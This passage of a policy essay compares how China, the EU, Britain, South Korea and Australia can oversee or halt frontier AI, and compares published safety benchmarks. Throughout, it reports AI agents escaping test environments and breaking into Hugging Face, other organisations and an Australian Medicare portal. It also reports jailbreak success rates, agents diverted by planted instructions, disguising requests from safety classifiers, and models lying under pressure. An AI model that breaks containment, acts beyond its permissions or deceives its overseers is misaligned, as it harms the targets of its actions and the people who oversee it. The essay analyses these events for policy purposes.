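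The Cairo Review's essay also lists conditions under which Beijing might take much tighter control of its laboratories:

- a company becomes indispensable and resists guidance;
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident;
- a war or a crisis over Taiwan breaks out;
- an American laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold first;
- Chinese developers come to depend on computing power abroad that Beijing can't control.

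Only the safety incident is clearly a reason to stop a project. In a war, or after an American breakthrough, Beijing would be more likely to use its power to speed one up.

Officials also have to find out about a dangerous project before they can stop it. Companies file when they want to offer a service to the public, so officials may not learn about a model while a laboratory is training and testing it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on an unreleased research model. If a Chinese company had run the same test, the 2023 measures would not have required it to file the model first. The company's party members or its cloud provider might have told officials about the project, but they would have had to recognise the danger and want to report it.

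People who learn of an AI accident in China might not want to report it. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness that resembled SARS, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Three weeks after the reprimand, the government closed off the city of 11 million people with a few hours' notice. The state could act quickly, but it had already lost time because local officials discouraged people from reporting bad news. An AI accident could develop in days rather than weeks, so a similar delay might do more damage.

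Local officials also have reasons to want AI companies to grow. The central government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Cities compete for the companies that could help meet this target, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes local governments using money to attract them. Shanghai's industry regulator, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), offers vouchers that help companies rent computing power, pay for access to models and buy training data.

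Some cities advertise their filings. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the capital has more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. If a city treats each filing as an economic success, its officials have less reason to delay one over a danger that the national standard doesn't mention. The central CAC can overrule them, but it relies partly on what they send.

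Close ties between companies and officials may make this worse. Fisman and Wang's study of worker deaths suggests that politically connected companies are treated leniently, and AI developers with state shareholders or strong local backing might be too. Beijing could counter this by rewarding provincial offices for finding serious faults in models rather than for the number of models they approve.

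Both views of China's power are partly right. Beijing could probably stop a project within a day if its leaders knew about it and wanted it stopped, whereas no American agency has clear legal authority to do so. China's leaders are much less certain to learn of the danger in time, or to stop a project they believed the country needed to keep up with the United States. In Mann's terms, China has well-established despotic power over AI firms. Its infrastructural power is strong for political content, where it has keyword lists, inspectors and years of practice, but unproven for the risks that would justify an emergency halt.

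### Users abroad, appeals and published weights

China's formal controls mostly protect people in mainland China. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the 2023 measures, and it has authority over nearly all the country's developers. But Bit Wise points out that a company waiting for approval could launch its product overseas first. The October draft would give Beijing more say over foreign use of the largest models, if the ministry adopts it as drafted.

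A company that disagrees with the CAC has few ways to object. Chinese law allows people to challenge some administrative decisions, but a model never formally fails filing. The developer keeps changing it until officials accept it, so there may be no decision to challenge. Complaining in public, as Anthropic did within hours of the Fable 5 order, is also difficult, because the state controls the press and the company will need the same officials' approval for its next product. A researcher who thinks the CAC has approved a dangerous model is in an even worse position, since the test results aren't public.

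Officials can easily lift most restrictions, for example by letting a suspended chatbot return or a company resubmit a model it has fixed. Restoring a company's confidence takes longer. Ant Group never revived its share sale, and Didi left the New York Stock Exchange within a year of its listing.

Published weights are the main exception. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model must still file the chatbot with the CAC, which keeps some control within China. But a developer that only publishes the weights may not be offering a "service" under the 2023 measures, and several of China's leading laboratories publish their best models this way. If one of those models later turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the government could shut down every chatbot in China that used it within a day, but people in other countries would still have the weights.

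## The European Union, Britain and others that regulate firms based abroad

China's internet regulator can summon the managers behind almost every model it worries about, but the European Union mostly can't, because the developers it most needs to supervise keep their staff, servers and unreleased models in the United States or China. France's Mistral is the main exception. The EU's leverage comes from its large market and a law that sets the terms for selling there. Britain has a smaller market and no law on frontier models, so it depends on developers agreeing to give its testers access to their models.

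### What the AI Act asks of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places some light duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. It adds heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", which are those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in America's proposed FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model must:

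1. notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it;
2. test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it poses in Europe;
3. protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and hacking;
4. report serious incidents without undue delay.

A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to count, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't release its developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market.

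None of these steps requires the Commission's approval. A developer that has done its tests and written them up can release the model the same day, whereas a Chinese company has to wait for the regulator to accept its filing.

The law doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that fills in much of the detail. Its safety chapter names four risks that a developer of the most capable models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. China's filing standard doesn't explicitly test for the first three.

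The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly has longer to report an incident. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, nine days after the attack began, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July rather than 16 July.

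### Who signed the code and who refused

Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they obey the law. Those that don't sign have to show this some other way. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, by 1 August 2025. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". TechInformed noted that the first list included no Chinese companies. For catastrophic safety, xAI's partial signature is worth nearly as much as a full one, because the other chapters deal with transparency and copyright.

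Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta still has to obey the Act, and The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* says companies outside the code lose the legal certainty it offers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

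### From a question to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It would normally begin with a request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, such a request is legally binding and must include a warning that the company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

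If a developer's answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface, and even to its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the office can require the developer to reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

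The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' turnover. That maximum is roughly four times what a year of daily fines for one violation would have cost the company under the FRONTIER Act's June draft.

The fine alone might not deter such a company. Suppose it expects to gain $1.5 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and sees a 50% chance of the maximum fine. The expected fine is $750 million, so it releases the model early. Now suppose that, along with the fine, the Commission would take the company's models off the European market for three months. If Europe provides a fifth of its turnover, this would cost it another $2.5 billion in sales. The expected penalty rises to $2 billion, so the company does better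 to finish the tests. The threat of losing the market deters the company more than the fine does, provided it believes the Commission would carry out that threat.

The Commission has shown that it will fine American technology companies. In July it fined Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. Ordering a popular AI model off the market would be a much bigger step, because European businesses that had built products on it would suffer too.

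### What Brussels has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

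The Commission sent questions about security to about ten developers of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in remarks reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies received questions. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model, which matters because the companies choose those experts.

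In October the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). On 9 October the Commission also held a special meeting on loss of control with its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to dangerous models.

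A month later Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the European Commission had sent both companies further questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to list every case in which a model broke out of containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

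On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The AI Office may not yet be able to do much more. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its tests found. The Commission is working on its own secure test environments and has appointed a lead scientific adviser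 for model testing. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best source of information on unreleased models.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during a test

The Commission may lose its first big case on a point of law. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased research model. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. According to Constantin, some lawyers think it doesn't.

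Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower argument, that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems more promising, because both companies sell other models in Europe and must assess the risks those models pose. If a company's agents get out of its test environment, its assessment of how well it can contain a similar model on sale may well be wrong too. But this argument applies to the unreleased model only indirectly, and it would be weak against a company with no similar model on the European market.

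How the courts read the exemption matters more than any fine. Under a broad reading, the Commission could act against a dangerous model only once its developer offered it to Europeans. It could not act before then, which is when the worst incident of 2026 happened.

### Britain's access by consent

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested frontier models since 2023. It has no legal right to see them, so it relies on agreements with developers. Developers have several reasons to agree. The institute's staff include researchers who used to work at leading laboratories, and it can draw on the government's classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, which companies lack. A company can also mention the institute's testing when it launches the model.

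At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet let the British institute do so. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before launch.

The best-documented effects on released products date from 2025. OpenAI said the institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons, and that OpenAI had fixed some by changing its software and retraining its classifiers. Anthropic said government testers had found a general way to disguise harmful requests from its classifiers, which led it to redesign the safeguards instead of fixing a single weakness. Both companies benefit from looking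 cooperative, but their accounts describe specific faults that they had missed. The companies changed the safeguards around their models, and no developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of the institute's findings.

In a test the institute ran in summer 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions online. Britain therefore had its own evidence of this behaviour and didn't have to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose about their own tests. The institute could tell developers what it had seen, but it couldn't require them to fix the problem before selling the model.

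The institute can also learn from models that are already public. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the results of the institute's joint tests of Kimi K3 with CAISI came out four days before the date by which Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights. This gave companies a few days' notice of what anyone would soon be able to run. If the model had been far more dangerous, Britain could have asked Moonshot to hold back the weights but couldn't have forced it to.

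This kind of testing is most useful for warning people about risks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 on a simulated attack on a company network. In 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. A hospital can respond to that information by updating its software, whatever the AI developers do.

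If a developer refused to cooperate, the institute could still test the public version of its model. But it couldn't switch off the safeguards to find out how capable the model is without them, as it did with the American models it compared with Kimi K3. It also couldn't read the company's incident logs, delay the release or impose a fine. The US government could also block the institute's access to models, since the June export order, read literally, required a licence before British testers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

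Britain has more potential leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Parliament could give ministers power over the work done there, and inspectors could easily visit the office. Google could respond by moving sensitive projects to California, so ministers would get the most from this power by using it rarely.

### South Korea's small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is binding but has much weaker penalties than the EU's law. It covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way to respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. The ministry can investigate suspected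 violations and order a company to stop or correct them.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion earns in about 13 seconds. The government also promised to impose no fines for at least the first year.

The law may still influence companies that want to keep Korean customers. A bank or a ministry would hesitate to buy from a developer that was defying a formal order, and the local representative gives officials someone to question when an incident occurs. But these effects depend on Korean buyers having a good alternative. A developer whose model was much better than its rivals' could pay the fine and probably keep most of its customers.

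### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

The EU and Korea at least require developers to give them information. Australia's government learned late, from OpenAI, that one of the company's agents had entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government responded with an inquiry.

Australian law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal data they hold, and operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. These duties were written with human hackers in mind, so they fall on the victim, which may not have noticed the intrusion. When an AI agent breaks in by accident, its developer is likely to know more than the victim and has no reason to stay anonymous. Requiring the developer to report the intrusion would make use of that knowledge.

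An inquiry held afterwards is a poor substitute. It can question Australian officials about how they secured the portal, but the engineers and logs it would need to explain the agent's behaviour are mostly in the United States. Unless American authorities help, it will depend heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. Its conclusions could still lead Parliament to legislate a reporting duty, or the government to put one in its contracts with AI companies.

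The EU's experience shows that a reporting duty wouldn't solve the whole problem. Virkkunen said that companies had filed incident reports, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO. A government can require developers to keep complete logs and search them for intrusions, which would help more than a shorter deadline for reporting what developers happen to notice.

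### Whether a market can change how models are trained

Critics of this kind of regulation argue that it drives products away without making them safer. Meta's behaviour in 2024 supports this argument. It said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. That autumn it released the multimodal Llama 3.2 models under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU but let everyone else use them.

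Companies often prefer one worldwide standard to a separate product for each market. Anu Bradford, a law professor, calls this the Brussels effect when the standard comes from the EU. It depends partly on whether a company can cheaply offer different versions of its product. Italy's dispute with OpenAI in 2023 produced both regional and worldwide changes. After the Italian privacy regulator made the company suspend ChatGPT there, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. During the dispute, it also gave users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training.

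Training a separate frontier model for one market is expensive. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in Europe and could either train a second model for Europe for $3 billion or make its only model meet the European standard for $1 billion. It will choose the second option, and the model will then meet the standard everywhere. Rules on security and testing also have effects outside Europe. A thief can steal the weights from the least protected copy, so the developer must protect every copy, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities apply wherever it sells the model.

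Release dates and filters are much easier to vary by region. If the Commission demanded a two-month delay, the developer could launch in America on schedule and in Europe two months later. It could also block certain answers only for users with European addresses.

The objection is therefore stronger against rules about what a model may do in Europe than against duties to test, secure and report, which make up most of the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. But there is no well-documented case yet of a developer training a frontier model differently because of the Act, and many of the companies that signed the code already had safety frameworks. The EU may so far have made it harder for them to abandon those frameworks. That would have some value, because companies do drop safety commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

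US political pressure may weaken the EU's position more than the threat that firms will leave. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could add to the tension. The Commission has to consider how the US government might act against European exports as well as how OpenAI might respond.

The EU is looking for sources of leverage beyond access to its market. It has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI since the American midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen also wants Europe to develop its own foundation models faster, so that it doesn't depend on American and Chinese ones. If that succeeded, the EU would regulate more developers within its borders, but it would also have its own companies to protect.

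### How Brussels and London compare

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to request information; probably months to restrict a model | Days to warn the public; no power to order a delay |
| Reach | Models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based; fines based on worldwide turnover | Whatever developers agree to show, plus models already on sale |
| Who can contest it | The developer, before the Commission and then in the EU's courts | The developer can simply refuse; outsiders have no formal way to object |
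| Reversal | The Commission can lift a restriction; repealing a duty takes new legislation | Ministers can change the institute's work, and developers can withdraw their cooperation |

The EU would be slow in an emergency. The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June, whereas the European Commission took about three weeks to send its first questions after gaining its powers. Some of that delay protects companies from arbitrary decisions, because the Commission has to give reasons and a court can cancel or reduce a fine. But the proceedings are largely confidential, so a European hospital that is worried about a model can file a complaint but may never learn what the model's tests showed.

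The EU's duties are harder to undo than an American executive order because a new Commission president couldn't repeal the AI Act without the support of the European Parliament and the member states. That president could still enforce it less, and outsiders might not notice for a long time. Britain's arrangement could end faster than either, since ministers could shrink the institute without a vote in Parliament and any developer could stop sending it models at any time.

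## Whether models are safer where the state has more control

China tests chatbots before the public can use them, the European Union requires developers to assess their own models, and the US government mostly relies on voluntary cooperation. Published safety test results don't show Chinese models doing best and American ones worst, as we would expect if more state control made models safer. They don't consistently show the reverse either. Most of these results also compare models that differ in many ways besides which government oversees them.

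### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would put the same questions, in the same languages, to models that are about equally capable and released in the same way. Capability matters because even if a weak model complies with a request for help with a virus, its answer may not be accurate or detailed enough to be useful. The release method matters because a company can put filters around a model it keeps on its own servers, but can't make others use filters once it publishes the weights.

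The hardest part of measuring whether state control makes models safer is separating the government's effect from the company's. If a rich American company with an experienced safety team makes a safer model than a Chinese start-up, the reason could be Chinese rules or the American company's money and experience. Researchers could compare many similar companies under different governments, but there are only about ten leading developers, and one of them is European. They could also compare the same companies before and after a new law, but they would need test results from before it took effect.

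Researchers also have to choose which version of a model to test. Chinese rules apply mainly to the service a company offers the public in China, including its keyword lists and monitoring. A researcher who downloads the weights and runs them in America may therefore be testing something the Chinese internet regulator never approved.

### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions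 planted to divert them from their task.

These gaps are too large to dismiss, but the 94% measures how badly the safeguards held up under attack, not how often the model helps someone who simply asks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) also notes that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights. So the test left out any filters DeepSeek uses on its own service.

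CAISI has a reason to pick tests that Chinese models fail, because it is part of the US Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI limited the risk of biased test selection by committing to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

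CAISI has also published findings that reflect well on a Chinese company. In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing developer Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on the model. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. Hijacking was one of DeepSeek's worst weaknesses in 2025, so this suggests the problem wasn't common to all Chinese developers.

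GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were mixed. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that had no stated malicious purpose and required turning a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

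CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on and the Chinese models without any added filters. That is realistic for a company deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but it puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage in a comparison of national rules. The biology test also measured whether answers were detailed, not whether they were correct, so a model that gave detailed but useless instructions would look more dangerous than one that refused.

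The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) can't show whose safeguards work better, because the American models ran without their filters.

### Nine companies on the same tests

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. They relied largely on public documents and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent out a survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer.

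The index includes results from Stanford University's HELM project and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Each gave the same tests to American, Chinese and European models. HarmBench, one of the tests HELM uses, measures how well a model resists jailbreaks. AIR-Bench measures the share of 5,694 requests that a model refuses, all of which break government rules or company policies. Both are scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

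| Developer | Country | Are its best model's weights public? | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | Overall index score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | No | 0.94 | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | No | 0.99 | 0.93 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | No | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | No | – | – | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
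| xAI | US | No | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | Yes | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Yes | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The American companies average 1.78 on the overall index, compared with 0.74 for the Chinese companies and 0.33 for Mistral. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is 2.01, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Being American is therefore a fairly weak predictor of a company's grade.

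Which country's models do better also depends on the test. The American models average 0.93 on HarmBench and the Chinese ones 0.82, but on AIR-Bench the Chinese models are slightly ahead, 0.86 to 0.83. Google's AIR-Bench score looks like a mistake, because all four of its category scores are above 0.80, but correcting it wouldn't change the order.

AIR-Bench rewards refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This may explain some of Z.ai's 0.94. XSTest, another HELM test, checks whether a model can be helpful as well as harmless. Z.ai scored only 0.46 on it, the lowest of the eight models, so it may be refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

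The overall grades depend heavily on what companies publish. That favours American companies, which often explain their safety work in public, over Chinese companies that may explain it mainly to a regulator. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, but they still can't tell whether a company that publishes little has poor safeguards or good ones it hasn't described.

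The institute has its own interests too. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two of its indicators have no bearing on whether a model will help someone make a weapon. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether the company's leaders endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

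Labelling is one area where Chinese rules seem to have worked. The index credits all three Chinese developers with labelling AI-generated text, but among the other six it found a working text watermark only at Google. It gives the Chinese developers credit because a Chinese standard requires labels, without checking every product, and regulators have caught some companies breaking the rules. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require.

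### Political questions and dangerous ones

If state control mainly affects the behavior the state tests for, Chinese models should refuse many political questions but answer many dangerous ones. Good evidence supports the first prediction.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu gave nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They chose subjects from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

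| Chinese model | Year | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |

Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

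Pan and Xu tested other explanations. If Chinese training data were the only cause, each model should have behaved very differently in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, they should have done about as badly on 30 less sensitive political questions, but there the gap between Chinese and American models shrank. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was also the only one released before China's 2023 rules took effect.

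That last comparison is suggestive, but one older model from a different company isn't enough to establish what the rules changed. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove cause and effect. According to their supporting information, they wrote the questions in June 2023, and most of the models date from that year. They disclose that they own shares in American technology companies, which they say did not influence the study.

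CAISI found a larger difference between languages in a newer model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In November 2025 tests, the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English (CAISI). Developers may censor most where officials are most likely to check, or the difference may come from training on Chinese text that the state had already censored.

Censored text reaches American models too. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study of propaganda among more than three million Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model tested. If American models have absorbed some of the same bias, comparing them with Chinese models underestimates how much Chinese censorship affects AI. Neither study shows that Beijing set out to influence American developers.

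The evidence on dangerous requests is more mixed. R1-0528 fits the prediction well. It was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by December 2025, and it answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because CAISI asked the political questions without a jailbreak, and the same jailbreak might have got past the censorship too.

The biology results fit the prediction less well. The Center for AI Safety tested models on hazardous virology questions that call for expert knowledge. The index describes the results as refusal rates but averages them as if lower were better, so they are probably the share of questions each model answered. If so, DeepSeek's and Mistral's models answered every question, Alibaba's and Google's 99.5%, Z.ai's 98%, OpenAI's 84%, xAI's 44% and Anthropic's 42%. The three Chinese models did badly, but Google's model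 and the French company Mistral's did just as badly without Chinese censorship.

Alibaba is the clearest exception to the prediction. It tied with OpenAI for the best score on HarmBench, although the Chinese filing standard doesn't explicitly require tests for hacking or biological weapons. Its foreign customers may want a model that resists jailbreaks, or its managers may care about misuse. The data therefore support the claim that Chinese companies censor what the state tells them to, but not the claim that they neglect everything else.

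### Open weights, money and late starts

HarmBench scores divide more clearly by whether a model's weights are public than by its developer's nationality. The three developers that publish their best model's weights scored 0.80 or less, while five of the six that keep them private scored at least 0.87. The sixth, Meta, has no score. If publishing weights were unrelated to the scores, the three open-weight models would have a 1 in 56 chance of taking the bottom three places. But searching through enough results will turn up some striking pattern by chance, and this one doesn't hold on AIR-Bench, where Z.ai, which publishes its weights, came first.

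Publishing weights doesn't in itself make a model easier to jailbreak through a company's website. But companies that publish may have less money for safety work, or may see little point in training a model to refuse when any user can remove that training. In that case, a Chinese developer that stopped publishing might improve its safeguards without any change in the law.

Money probably matters as well, though a company's managers still have to choose to spend it on safety. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, so spending 1% of it on a safety team would pay for only a handful of researchers. Alibaba, a much larger company under the same government, did far better than Z.ai on HarmBench. But xAI had plenty of money and computing power and still got a failing grade overall, because the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

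The three companies with failing grades in the index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, come from the United States, China and France, and all three started in 2023. They had less time than OpenAI or Google to hire safety researchers and more reason to spend their first years catching up. Their late start explains the grades better than nationality does, though three companies are too few to be sure.

Chinese developers are also behind in capability. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. If safeguards improve with each generation, it would be fairer to compare a Chinese model with an older American one of equal capability. CAISI partly did this with GLM-5.2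 by including Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which has similar hacking skills, in its safeguard and security tests.

American export controls may account for some of the difference in computing power. A Chinese developer with few chips has to choose between training a better model and running more safety tests on the one it has. If it chooses training, its model's weak safeguards are partly a result of American policy.

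State control can also influence some of these factors. If Beijing encourages companies to publish weights, and published models have weaker safeguards, then Chinese policy contributes to the weakness. Comparing only open-weight models would remove that effect from the results. Adjusting for differences in safety teams could also hide an effect of policy, because a law can make companies hire safety staff.

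DeepSeek and Mistral are the closest match between companies under different governments. Both are young and publish their best models' weights. DeepSeek scored 0.68 to Mistral's 0.47 on HarmBench and 0.78 to 0.40 on AIR-Bench. Chinese rules might explain some of DeepSeek's lead, since a company that must train its model to refuse political questions gets practice in training refusals. But DeepSeek is also the more capable developer, which might explain some of the lead too.

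Mistral's low scores count somewhat against the EU's rules, because the company signed the code of practice and released the tested model months after the AI Act's duties took effect. But the Act doesn't set a minimum refusal rate, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the duties when HELM's results came out. A test of Mistral's next model would give better evidence of whether enforcement works.

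### Why the tests say little about loss of control

Most of these tests measure what a model says in response to harmful requests. Loss of control is a different danger, because a model could refuse every question about pathogens and still break out of its test environment while trying to finish an ordinary task.

The events of July 2026 show that the grades can predict little. The index's reviewers, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, which had the best overall grade, then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

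This doesn't mean that the lower-ranked companies are safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the world's most capable agents, which are more likely to succeed in breaking out. Both companies also told the public what had happened. A Chinese laboratory might have had similar accidents and reported them only to officials, or might not have noticed them. Nobody has a count of accidents that would allow a comparison between companies.

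A few of the tests come closer to the problem. MASK, used by the Center for AI Safety, measures how often a model can be pressured into lying, which matters because a model that lies to its testers is harder to control. Z.ai's model lied 15.8% of the time, Anthropic's 17.1% and Google's 53.8%. But the scores again vary widely within each country, and lying under pressure from a user isn't the same as secretly working against a developer.

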